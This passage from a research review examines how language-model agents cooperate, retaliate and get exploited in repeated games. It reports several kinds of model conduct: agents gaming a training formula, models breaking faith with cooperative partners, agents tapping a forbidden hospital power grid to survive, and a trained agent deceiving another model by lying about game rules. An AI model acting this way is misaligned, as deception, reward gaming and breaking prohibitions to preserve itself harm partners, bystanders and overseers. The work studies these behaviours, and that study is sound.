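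The description made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperate more with a permanent defector and with a partner that moved at random, and both models earned less as a result. GPT-5 barely changed towards the permanent defector and became modestly more cooperative with the random partner, but its cooperation rate rose to nearly 100% with partners who returned cooperation. Without the description, GPT-5 had often defected in the final round.

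Measuring retention by raw cooperation rates would reverse this comparison. Against the opponent that always defects, GPT-5 would score near zero, and GPT-4o would score higher because it lets itself be exploited.

Sakai and colleagues also set one trait at a time to 1 or 5, and agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o earned less than it did when any other trait was changed, because it cooperated so much with the defector and the random partner. GPT-5 gave away less. With agreeableness at 1, neither model ever cooperated, even with partners who always cooperated.

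The prompt also told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. This goal might explain why GPT-5 limited its kindness towards the defector, but it can't explain the constant defection at an agreeableness of 1, which loses points against tit-for-tat. GPT-5 seems to have always followed the selfish description but used some judgment in following the kind one. The test used GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting, so the results may not hold when the model reasons for longer.

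### Extortion and "passive compliance"

A player that always defects is a crude exploiter, because it soon gives any attentive partner a reason to stop cooperating. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make its partner's cooperation worthwhile, while keeping most of the benefit. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against opponents that included extortionists and generous players. The strong extortionist cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, 54% of the time after defecting on a cooperative partner, and never after its partner defects. The generous players always return cooperation and sometimes forgive a defection.

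Jung and colleagues prompted the models to maximize their total score, not to cooperate, so this part of the study measured how the models behaved by default when given a selfish goal. They calculated how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much less often it cooperated after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat would score 100 points on the second measure.

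| Model | Extra cooperation with generous opponents | Fall after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues call the behavior of the last two models "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves a model open to exploitation. Llama cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Gemma hardly distinguished between opponents, but neither did Olmo, so the results don't divide cleanly between reasoning and instruction-tuned models. Neither measure includes the overall level of cooperation, so a model that nearly always defected would score close to zero on both.

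Complying with an extortionist isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The probabilities above imply that a player who always cooperates with the strong extortionist earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while the extortionist earns about 3.7. A player who always defects earns 1, so giving in nearly doubles the player's score if the opponent is a fixed program. Retaliation makes sense if the opponent can learn from it, or if others are watching and will choose their own strategies in response. These matches offered no such benefit, so they can show that a model tolerates exploitation but not that this lowered its score.

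### Instructions about the game instead of the character

Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem. In its written reasoning, it often treated the next round as the only one, estimated the chance that the opponent would cooperate, and concluded that defection would score higher. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous opponents then rose from 53 to 80 points, while the drop in its cooperation after a betrayal stayed at about 90. It cooperated with generous opponents for longer but still stopped cooperating with extortionists.

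The reminder, which never mentions kindness, produced a better result than the personality descriptions did in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It may have worked because it corrected the model's view of the game and let the model choose its partner. An instruction can also state the rule itself, as when experimenters prompt a model to play tit-for-tat for comparison with trained agents.

The evidence for the reminder is thin, though. Jung and colleagues tried it on only two models: Qwen, a reasoning model, rose from 53 to 80 points, and Llama, an instruction-tuned model, barely changed (from −12 to −10). Their summary makes the contrast look larger because it compares each model's score with the reminder to its whole group's average without it. Reasoning models therefore appear to jump from 29 to 80 points, and instruction-tuned models appear to get worse, although Llama improved slightly.

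Jung and colleagues also wrote a more detailed instruction, for a "Resilient Cooperator". It told the model to cooperate by default, punish a defection briefly and mildly, then try to restore cooperation, and not to defect just because the game was ending. They put five copies of a model in a group where every pair played ten rounds. When only two copies had the instruction, each of those two played against three partners without it and one with it.

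In these mixed groups, the instructed copies cooperated less than they did when all five had the instruction, by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen, 5.7 for Llama, 12.1 for Olmo, 19.0 for DeepSeek and 23.5 for Gemma. Gemma's first defection also came more than six rounds earlier. The instruction allowed punishment, so some decline is consistent with following it. The published figures don't separate brief punishment from abandoning cooperation, so Gemma could have been following the instruction or could have stopped following it.

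### Steering without an instruction

Activation steering adds no words to the prompt, so it can test whether exploitation depends on a model taking words too literally. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter open model, towards agreeableness, the trait that mattered most in the prompts of Sakai and colleagues. Without steering, the model's median rate of cooperation with a permanent defector was 0%, and it retaliated for 100% of a random opponent's defections. With steering, it cooperated with the permanent defector 44% of the time and retaliated for 25% of the random opponent's defections.

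The game used prison terms as payoffs, and two steered copies playing each other served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered copies. So steering produced the same trade-off as the agreeable prompt did in GPT-4o. The weakness seems to come from general agreeableness, whichever method produces it.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for more specific directions with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. The candidates were features that respond to recognizable concepts. Chojnacki measured the model's fourth move after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. In Gemma-2B, adding a feature for "sacrifice" gave an average defection probability of 22%, and subtracting it gave 69%. A feature for "trust", which sounds more relevant, made almost no difference (47% against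 50%).

In Llama3-8B, the probability of defection was 75% with a "good faith" feature subtracted and 47% with it added. Chojnacki's headline reduction of 28 percentage points compares these two conditions. But the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature to it would reduce defection by about 23 points.

The probability of defection fell almost steadily as the "good faith" steering grew stronger for every history, including those in which the partner had defected three times in a row. But the experiment can't show how much a steered model would lose to an exploiter, because no opponent could respond to the fourth move.

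## Can training produce cooperation that an exploiter cannot break?

Training can give a model practice at returning cooperation and punishing betrayal, while a prompt can only instruct it to do so. Piche and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, by having it play social dilemmas against partners that were also learning. They wanted agents that would cooperate with cooperators and stop when a partner took advantage. They then tested the agents against greedy opponents and against new agents whose only task was to earn as much as possible from them.

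### The three games

The simplest game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues called the moves A and B and did not name the game, since the model's training data probably includes a great deal about it.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and at least one kind of item is always worth more to one player than to the other. Both players see all the values. Each player claims a number of hats, books and balls without talking to the other. If the claims on one kind of item add up to more than ten, the game divides the ten in proportion to the claims.

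Suppose each hat is worth 10 points to Alice, each book is worth 10 to Bob, and every other item is worth 1. If Alice claims no books, Bob claims no hats, and they split the balls evenly, each earns 105 points. If both claim everything, each gets five of every item and earns 60. If only Bob claims everything, he earns about 112 and Alice earns about 53.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so they have to exchange messages to find out who should get the coins. Each player sends one message and both submit a claim, then the game reveals the hands and the claims. A player who was lied to therefore learns of it before the next round and can punish it then. The two players do best by telling the truth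 and giving all the coins to whoever holds the winning hand.

These two games are harder to play well than the prisoner's dilemma, but they offer an exploiter less. Defecting against a perfect cooperator raises a player's score by 67% in the prisoner's dilemma (5 instead of 3). Calculated from the rules and averaged over the possible values and hands, the gain is 11% in Split No-Comm (141.7 instead of 127.5) and 5% in Trust-and-Split (52.5 instead of 50, if both players are honest about their hands). The cooperator still loses about half its score in both games.

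### Why rewarding the total is not enough

Rewarding an agent for both players' combined points is an obvious way to train it to cooperate, but it also rewards the agent for letting itself be exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector earns the pair 0 + 5 = 5 points, while defecting against one earns them only 1 + 1 = 2. An agent rewarded for the total should therefore keep cooperating with a defector unless it can expect punishment to change its partner's behavior.

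Piche and colleagues trained agents this way in Trust-and-Split, and the agents earned 49.9 points each with one another, out of a possible 50. The exploiters were agents trained only on their own points, which had become greedy through ordinary self-play. Against them, the cooperators earned 17.5 points a round while the greedy agents earned 50.6. A cooperator that claimed every coin whenever it held the winning hand would have averaged 25, so the trained cooperators probably gave up coins even in rounds when the coins were worth more to them.

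In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) considered the same reward in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it shifted the stable outcome to the rewarded agent cooperating while its partner defects. The combined-points reward that Tennant and colleagues used has the same weakness in principle.

### The Advantage Alignment update

Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent's concern for its partner depend on how well the agent has done in the game so far.

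Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to better results than usual and less likely if it led to worse ones. The difference from the usual result is the action's advantage. To estimate it, Piche and colleagues ran several games with the same random draws, so that any difference in scores came from what the players did. If an agent earned 20 points from round four onwards and the other games in its group averaged 17 over the same rounds, its advantage in round four would be +3. (The actual calculation gives later points somewhat less weight.)

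Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit₁(t) = A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| credit₁(t) | How strongly training encourages (if positive) or discourages (if negative) agent 1's action in round t |
| A₁(t) | Agent 1's own advantage in round t |
| A₂(t) | The opponent's advantage in round t |
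| A₁(k) | Agent 1's advantage in an earlier round k |
| γ (gamma) | A discount between 0 and 1 that gives recent rounds more weight than distant ones |
| β (beta) | The strength of the added term; at 0, only ordinary training remains |

Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose there has been one earlier round, in which agent 1's advantage was −1. In the current round, agent 1 does something that gives the opponent an advantage of +2. The sum over earlier rounds is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so the added term is

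1 × 0.9 × 2 × (−0.9) = −1.62

Training therefore discourages agent 1 from helping this opponent. Reversing either sign reverses the result:

| | Action helps the opponent (+2) | Action hurts the opponent (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Last round went badly for agent 1 (−1) | −1.62 | +1.62 |
| Last round went well for agent 1 (+1) | +1.62 | −1.62 |

The added term can outweigh the agent's immediate interest. If helping gives agent 1 an advantage of −1 in the current round, its total credit is −1 + 1.62 = +0.62 after a good round and −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 after a bad one. Over many games, it learns to help partners who have treated it well. This is close to tit-for-tat, though the reward doesn't include that rule. However, the formula doesn't account for who caused a bad round, so an agent that lost points through its own mistake would also learn to help less.

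*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) derived the term for small neural networks, and the policy it produced in the prisoner's dilemma closely resembled tit-for-tat. The derivation assumes that the opponent tends to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, so an agent can change the opponent's behavior by changing which actions are rewarded. An older method, LOLA, also learned tit-for-tat, by calculating how the opponent's next training step would respond to the agent's moves. The computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on a model with seven billion parameters.

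Piche and colleagues set the strength of the added term, β, to the smallest value that reliably kept agents from learning to be greedy. This was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, agents gamed the formula. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent could raise the added term by doing badly while its opponent also did badly.

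The added term wasn't enough on its own. In half of the training games, the agent played an earlier version of itself, and without these older partners the agent fell to the greedy level in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, the agent did fine without them, but learning stalled if the games in a group didn't share their random draws. When Piche and colleagues kept the older partners but removed the added term, all the runs turned greedy.

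### Results against fixed partners

The table gives average points per round, with the first-named player's score first. The cooperators and greedy players in Split No-Comm are simple programs. Those in Trust-and-Split are trained models, because such a program can't hold the conversation.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
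| Cooperator v. greedy | 68.3 v. 141.7 | 17.5 v. 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment v. greedy | 82.0 v. 86.5 | 26.2 v. 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment v. cooperator | 134.0 v. 102.7 | 44.9 v. 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The best reply to a partner that claims everything is to claim everything too, which earns 82.5 in one game and 27.5 in the other. The Advantage Alignment agents got 99% and 95% of those amounts, so these partners took very little from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents lost only the opening round to a partner that always defects, as tit-for-tat does.

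The greedy player's own score matters at least as much, because it determines whether exploitation is worth trying. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player earned 50.6 against an unconditional cooperator, slightly more than the 49.9 that two cooperators earn from each other, so it had no reason to change. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it earned 30.0 but could have earned about 41.6 by playing as that agent does. In Split No-Comm, the corresponding scores against an Advantage Alignment agent are 86.5 and 109.8.

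With unconditional cooperators, though, the trained agents took more than their share. In Split No-Comm they earned 134.0, more than the 127.5 available from full cooperation, and left their partners with 102.7. A partner that never punishes gives a reciprocal agent no selfish reason to take less. A cooperative disposition is defined by choices made when selfishness would earn more, so these agents are less cooperative than they appear from their scores with one another.

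Part of this exploitation comes from failed training runs. Each average covers eight runs, two of which produced greedy agents. If those two behaved like the greedy players in the table, the other six would have averaged about 131 against the cooperator's 114 in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, they would have scored about the same as the cooperator, roughly 43 points to 44. This rough calculation suggests that the successful runs produced much fairer partners than the overall averages indicate. Excluding the failed runs barely changes the scores against greedy players.

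### The same rule as an instruction

Piche and colleagues also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. It broadly did so in the prisoner's dilemma, so in this simplest game a few sentences of instruction gave much the same protection as training.

For Split No-Comm, the instruction had to define cooperation as claiming all of an item worth more to oneself, none of an item worth more to the other player, and half when the values were equal. Defecting meant claiming everything. For Trust-and-Split, cooperation included being honest about one's hand, and a lie counted as a defection. In both games, the prompted model did not achieve the robust cooperation that the trained agents did.

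The instruction was clear enough in each case, but it is harder to carry out in the later games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model only has to copy its partner's last letter. In Split No-Comm, it has to use three earlier pairs of values and three claims to decide whether its partner cooperated, then work out its own three claims from new values. It also has to classify claims that fall between the two definitions, such as seven hats out of ten. One misreading can lead the model to punish a cooperative partner, and between two reciprocators, a mistaken defection can set off reprisals like those Willis and colleagues saw in their matches with random errors.

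The prompted model may therefore have failed because it couldn't apply the rule, even if it kept trying to. Training rewarded the outcomes of whole games, so it gave the agents both practice in reading a partner's claims and a reason to respond to them. They were prompted only to maximize their own points, with no mention of reciprocity. Piche and colleagues did not separate these two effects, but they could easily be separated by telling the prompted model after each round whether its partner had cooperated. If the tit-for-tat instruction then worked, the difference between prompting and training would be mostly one of skill, and a larger model might close it without any special training.

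Recent frontier models already seem able to defend themselves against exploiters. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models trade as customers and suppliers under contracts. When a partner defected immediately, the models retaliated in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But as a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol defected without provocation in 90% of games, typically by keeping the final payment once it had all the goods. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit than the study's contract-keeping baseline by often defecting on a customer that kept its side of the contract. Models like these may need little extra training to resist exploiters, but they still lack restraint towards cooperative partners.

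### Opponents trained to find a weakness

A fixed greedy player is a limited test because it never changes its strategy. A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, while the people dealing with it can train their own agents against it for as long as they like.

To imitate that situation, Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B and trained a new Qwen agent to earn as much as it could from it in Trust-and-Split. The new agent started badly, but after roughly 50 training steps it was exploiting a model many times its size, and the gap in earnings kept growing. Some of its gains came from lying about the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 Nano produced the same pattern after about 150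 steps.

They then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them. Across eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate. These agents were still maximizing only their own points, and cooperating earned them more.

The contrast is striking, but the two tests differed in several ways. The Advantage Alignment agents had practiced the game at length, and GPT-OSS-120B had not. GPT-OSS-120B also ran at its low reasoning setting, and its belief that scissors beat rock was more a factual mistake than excessive kindness. A reminder of which hand wins might have removed much of the weakness. Piche and colleagues also did not train an opponent against the prompted tit-for-tat model, so it's unclear how well a written rule would have held up against the same attack.

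The new agents' failure to exploit Advantage Alignment also doesn't prove that no exploit exists. The agents used one learning method, and Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. An attacker with a larger model or a different method might find an exploit.

Attackers may not need access to their target, because they could train an exploiter against a freely available model and then use it on a closed one. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a fixed seller that ran on the same model, and rewarded the buyer for the share of the available gain it captured. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, went through a period of deadlocks, and then became more persuasive. After training, it also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in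 training. However, hard bargaining over a price isn't the same as betraying a cooperative partner, and the training setup blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

A model that updates its weights during deployment can still be exploited, because an opponent can steer what it learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2-2b-it to steer another in the prisoner's dilemma. The other copy updated its weights after every 20-round game. The steering copy updated only after five games, so it could learn how its own behavior affected its opponent's training. By the end, the steering copy earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent earned 0.10, which means the opponent had learned to cooperate with a model that almost always defected. Two copies that learned in the ordinary way earned 1 point each per round.

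The same technique can also teach cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the steering copy's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. Its opponent learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 points a round, although the opponent's own payoffs still favored defecting.

An agent can adjust to its partner and still be exploitable. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models (networks that predict the next step in a series, but not language models) to find the most profitable reply to whatever strategy they faced. When they froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. To resist extortion, an agent must be willing to punish an unfair partner even when giving in would earn more, at least in the short term. Tit-for-tat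 does this by design, and the Advantage Alignment term rewards it directly by giving positive credit for hurting an opponent after a bad round.

### How reliable is the training?

In Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended at the greedy level. In the prisoner's dilemma, one was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a technical fault in which the probabilities used in training drifted from those the model had when it generated its moves. This corrupted the updates until the agents' language degraded and they often failed to follow the answer format.

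A developer could catch such failures by testing each agent before release and discarding the greedy ones. A training run took about six hours for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 for Trust-and-Split on a single high-end graphics processor, so training a few extra agents would not be expensive at this scale.

A more worrying limitation is that all the successful agents come from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Piche and colleagues applied the Trust-and-Split recipe to Olmo3 7B Instruct, an open model of similar size, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. They hadn't adjusted the settings for Olmo, so better settings might fix this. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a second model family, let alone on a frontier model.

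Training also requires the opponent's rewards, which real opponents would not share. The formula includes the opponent's advantage, which can't be calculated without them. A developer can easily get these rewards when training an agent against copies of itself, and the finished agent doesn't need them. Needing them would be a serious obstacle to training against another company's agents.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, found a way to avoid this problem in small networks. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to a move, then estimates the partner's gain by imagining that the two players have swapped positions. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a partner expected to cooperate, the agent values cooperating at 3 for itself and 3 for the partner, a total of 6. It values defecting at 5 for itself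 and 0 for the partner, a total of 5, so cooperating scores higher. The agent also learns a hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated gain, and it switches between the two policies according to how cooperative the partner has been. When Morri and colleagues froze such an agent, ordinary learners that would otherwise have ended up defecting learned to cooperate with it. Swapping positions works only if both players have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same way, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma but may not be true of a buyer and a seller.

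Weis and colleagues trained agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without using the opponent's rewards or a special term in the formula. The agents used ordinary reinforcement learning on their own points, and played half their games with other learners and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Without the random strategies, or with a label that identified the partner, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues explain that playing with varied, unknown partners forces an agent to learn to read and adapt to each one. Adaptable agents can extort one another, and when both try, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

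This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term turned greedy, even though they also met a range of partners. But those partners were all earlier versions of the same agent, so they may have been too alike. Training Qwen without the term against a deliberately varied set of strategies would show whether variety alone is enough for a language model.

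### More than two players

Everything above involves pairs, where an agent knows who treated it badly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to larger groups by adding up the second term over all the other players. The sum over the agent's own past advantages is the same for each of them, so if one member of a group of five exploits the agent, the formula also discourages the agent from helping the other three. Free riders cause the same difficulty in public goods games, and it may limit how far trained reciprocity can protect cooperation in a group.

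Fine-tuning can produce very high cooperation in groups without any such formula. In *The Memory Curse*, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on written reasoning about long-term consequences raised cooperation from 50.3% to 99.9% in a three-player public goods game where players could see the last 80 rounds. But the players were all copies of the same tuned model, so the result doesn't show whether the model reciprocates or is generous unconditionally. In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded for the total score looked just as good until they met a greedy partner.

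## Does cooperation hold when defecting starts to pay more?

A model can face pressure to defect even when its partner behaves well. The reward for defecting may rise, the game may be about to end, or cooperating may put the model at risk of going out of business. Most experiments on these pressures study default dispositions. Two of them also gave the models instructions, and retention can be calculated for one of those two.

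### Payoff size and payoff ratios

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten raises the stakes but leaves the choice the same. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 50 points and cooperating earns 30, instead of 5 and 3, and a player who cares only about points should act as before. Making a player give up more points to cooperate, while the benefit of cooperating stays fixed, changes the choice.

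Small open models cooperate only a little less when defecting becomes more profitable. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at three stages: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In the public goods game, lowering a player's own return on each unit it contributed from 0.8 to 0.4 raised its net loss per unit from 0.2 to 0.6. The fully trained models' contribution rate fell from 42.2% to 31.4%, while the base models' fell only from 59.8% to 57.2%.

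In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time at every payoff. That is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so their steadiness probably doesn't come from a firm disposition to cooperate. The fully trained models cooperated about 9% to 12% of the time in that game, so their rate could not fall much further.

Newer models can cooperate much less when cooperating costs more. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), Gemma 4 cooperated 77% of the time when cooperating cost $1.50 and produced a benefit of $3, but never when the cost rose to $4.50. The cost then exceeds the benefit, so refusing is hardly selfish. Multiplying both the cost and the benefit by a thousand raised cooperation from 77% to 89% for Gemma, from 33% to 38% for Qwen 3.8, and from 36% to 69% for Muse. The paper concludes that the size of the payoffs generally doesn't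 matter, which fits most of its results but not Muse's.

Kundu and colleagues also found no qualitative change when they multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10. When they raised only the benefit cooperation brought to the partner, models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. In Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 also defected less as cooperation became more rewarding.

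A larger experiment found that payoff size can matter a great deal and can interfere with instructions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five models played a copy of itself. Players had to minimize penalties, which were 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and 0 for a lone defector and 10 for its partner. In each game, the researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

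When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when given the selfish instruction than when given the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the reverse, cooperating more when given the cooperative instruction, as expected.

The prompt's story may have contributed to the odd result. It described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who helps the police, not the other suspect. That could explain why the cooperative line backfired, but not why the size of the penalties made a difference. Retention also can't be calculated, because every player received one of the two lines and so there is no uninstructed baseline.

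### Moral stories and the threat of bankruptcy

Many real temptations to defect come with a moral reason not to. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) added such reasons to a test called MoralSim. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 played a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game. Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones. In the moral versions, cooperating meant reporting earnings truthfully under a signed contract, training a language model without violating users' privacy, or keeping a household cleaner as safe as advertised. The partner always cooperated or always defected. In half the runs, a player went bankrupt if its income fell below 20 in any month. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

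In a month with 88 customers, the two companies selling cleaner get 44 each if both use the safe formula. If only one uses a cheaper, harmful formula, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both use the harmful formula, a scandal shrinks the market to 60 customers and each gets 30.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions than in the neutral one. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, but Qwen3-235B's rose only from 0% to 7.9%. In the public goods game, the rate is the share of its money that a player contributed. The table below gives each factor's effect in percentage points, calculated from the scores Backmann and colleagues report for all 32 combinations.

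| Model | Public goods game instead of prisoner's dilemma | Contract story instead of neutral version | Defecting partner instead of cooperating one | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +33 | +29 | −47 | −18 |
| GPT-4o | +33 | +52 | −16 | −11 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +28 | +55 | −1 | −7 |
| o3-mini | +39 | +43 | −17 | −24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +39 | +30 | −14 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +45 | +29 | −24 | −2 |
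| DeepSeek V3 | +14 | +31 | −9 | +1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +22 | +27 | −15 | −7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +10 | +21 | −8 | −6 |

By this measure, the contract story had the largest effect on six models. Backmann and colleagues emphasize the type of game more. They fitted a statistical model to predict the scores, then scrambled one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The type of game accounted for 24% to 62% of the total importance, the contract story for 12% to 41%, the partner for 8% to 37%, and survival risk for at most 14%. The partner was the most important factor only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contract story applies to a quarter of the combinations, so even a large effect there explains less of the overall variation.

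The models cooperated more in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, but incentives are unlikely to explain the difference. In all three moral versions of the public goods game, the pool is shared equally but never multiplied. A player who pays in 93 gets 46.5 back and the partner gets the other 46.5, so contributing costs the player 46.5 and earns the pair nothing. In money terms, this isn't a social dilemma. Cooperating costs less in the prisoner's dilemma with 88 customers, where using the safe formula costs a company 22 if its rival also uses it and 8 if the rival doesn't. The two companies also earn more together when both use it.

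Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may make defection look legitimate by listing it as an option, and that the public goods game allows partial contributions. Counting only full contributions lowered GPT-4o's score markedly but hardly changed the scores of DeepSeek R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The public goods prompts also included the amount required by the contract or for product safety, which gave a compliant model an obvious number to enter.

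The risk of bankruptcy had a small average effect on most models, but in some stories a model that had always cooperated almost or entirely stopped. The risk cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation from 51% to 17% in the prisoner's dilemma but left it at 67% in the public goods game. With a partner who always cooperated, Claude's cooperation in the privacy story fell from 100% of rounds to 1.7%. With the same kind of partner, o3-mini's cooperation in the contract story fell from 100% to 0%.

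Those partners posed no threat. If both companies in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each keeps half of the market and is safe as long as the market has at least 40 customers. A company that cooperates but is betrayed keeps only a quarter, which is too little if the market has fewer than 80. The models couldn't know at the start that their partner would never betray them, but after a few rounds their records showed only cooperation. They apparently switched to defecting as a precaution.

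GPT-4o had the opposite problem, because its cooperation was very stable and often put the company out of business. In the public goods version of the contract story, it contributed 98.6% of its earnings even when bankruptcy was possible and the partner contributed nothing. Across the moral versions, it avoided bankruptcy in only 53.9% of the rounds where bankruptcy was at stake, compared with 100% in the neutral version.

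### Scarcity, with and without an instruction

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) threatened the survival of the agents themselves, rather than that of a company as in MoralSim. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or tap a power grid described in the prompt as forbidden because it supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarce setting, all four would survive if each drew 2.5 units from the battery. In the two more generous settings, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

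Scarcity significantly changed the behavior of five of the 11 models. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid 19.7 times per game in abundance and 31.3 times in scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped it in any setting. The models that avoided the grid often ran out of power, although dividing the battery fairly would have saved them all.

Almost no agent transferred power to another. Mohammadi and Yavari treat this as a striking lack of cooperation, but agents that shared the battery fairly never needed to transfer power, and a transfer required both agents to be at the same table. Whether agents leave the grid alone is the better test, because doing so protects other people but leaves the agent worse off.

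Mohammadi and Yavari also tested two of the worst-behaving models with moral and emotional directives in the prompt, including text about guilt after harmful acts. Their results include all four numbers needed to calculate retention. The rates below are grid taps per agent per turn.

| Model | Abundance, no directives | Abundance, directives | Scarcity, no directives | Scarcity, directives | Retention |
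|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37% | 3% | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 5% | 69% | 16% | 126% |

For Qwen, the directives prevented 34 taps per hundred agent-turns in abundance and 20 in scarcity, so 59% of their effect remained. Gemini's figure exceeds 100% because there were more taps to prevent in scarcity. But the directives prevented a smaller share of Gemini's taps in scarcity (77%) than in abundance (89%). For Qwen, that share fell from 92% in abundance to 33% in scarcity.

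The same directives therefore held up well in one model and poorly in the other. Some agents given the directives planned to tap the grid first and make amends later, which Mohammadi and Yavari call "Transactional Morality". They also tried program code that added a message about guilt only after an agent had tapped the grid. In scarcity, this reduced Qwen's rate to 13% but did no better than the directives for Gemini. In abundance, the directives worked slightly better for both. The models are old and the test concerns harm to outsiders rather than betrayal of a partner, but few studies include an uninstructed comparison both with and without pressure.

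### The last round

A game with a known end contains a natural experiment. In the last round, the payoffs and the partner are the same as in the round before, but nobody can punish a defection any more. Affonso reports cooperation round by round in the ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
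| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
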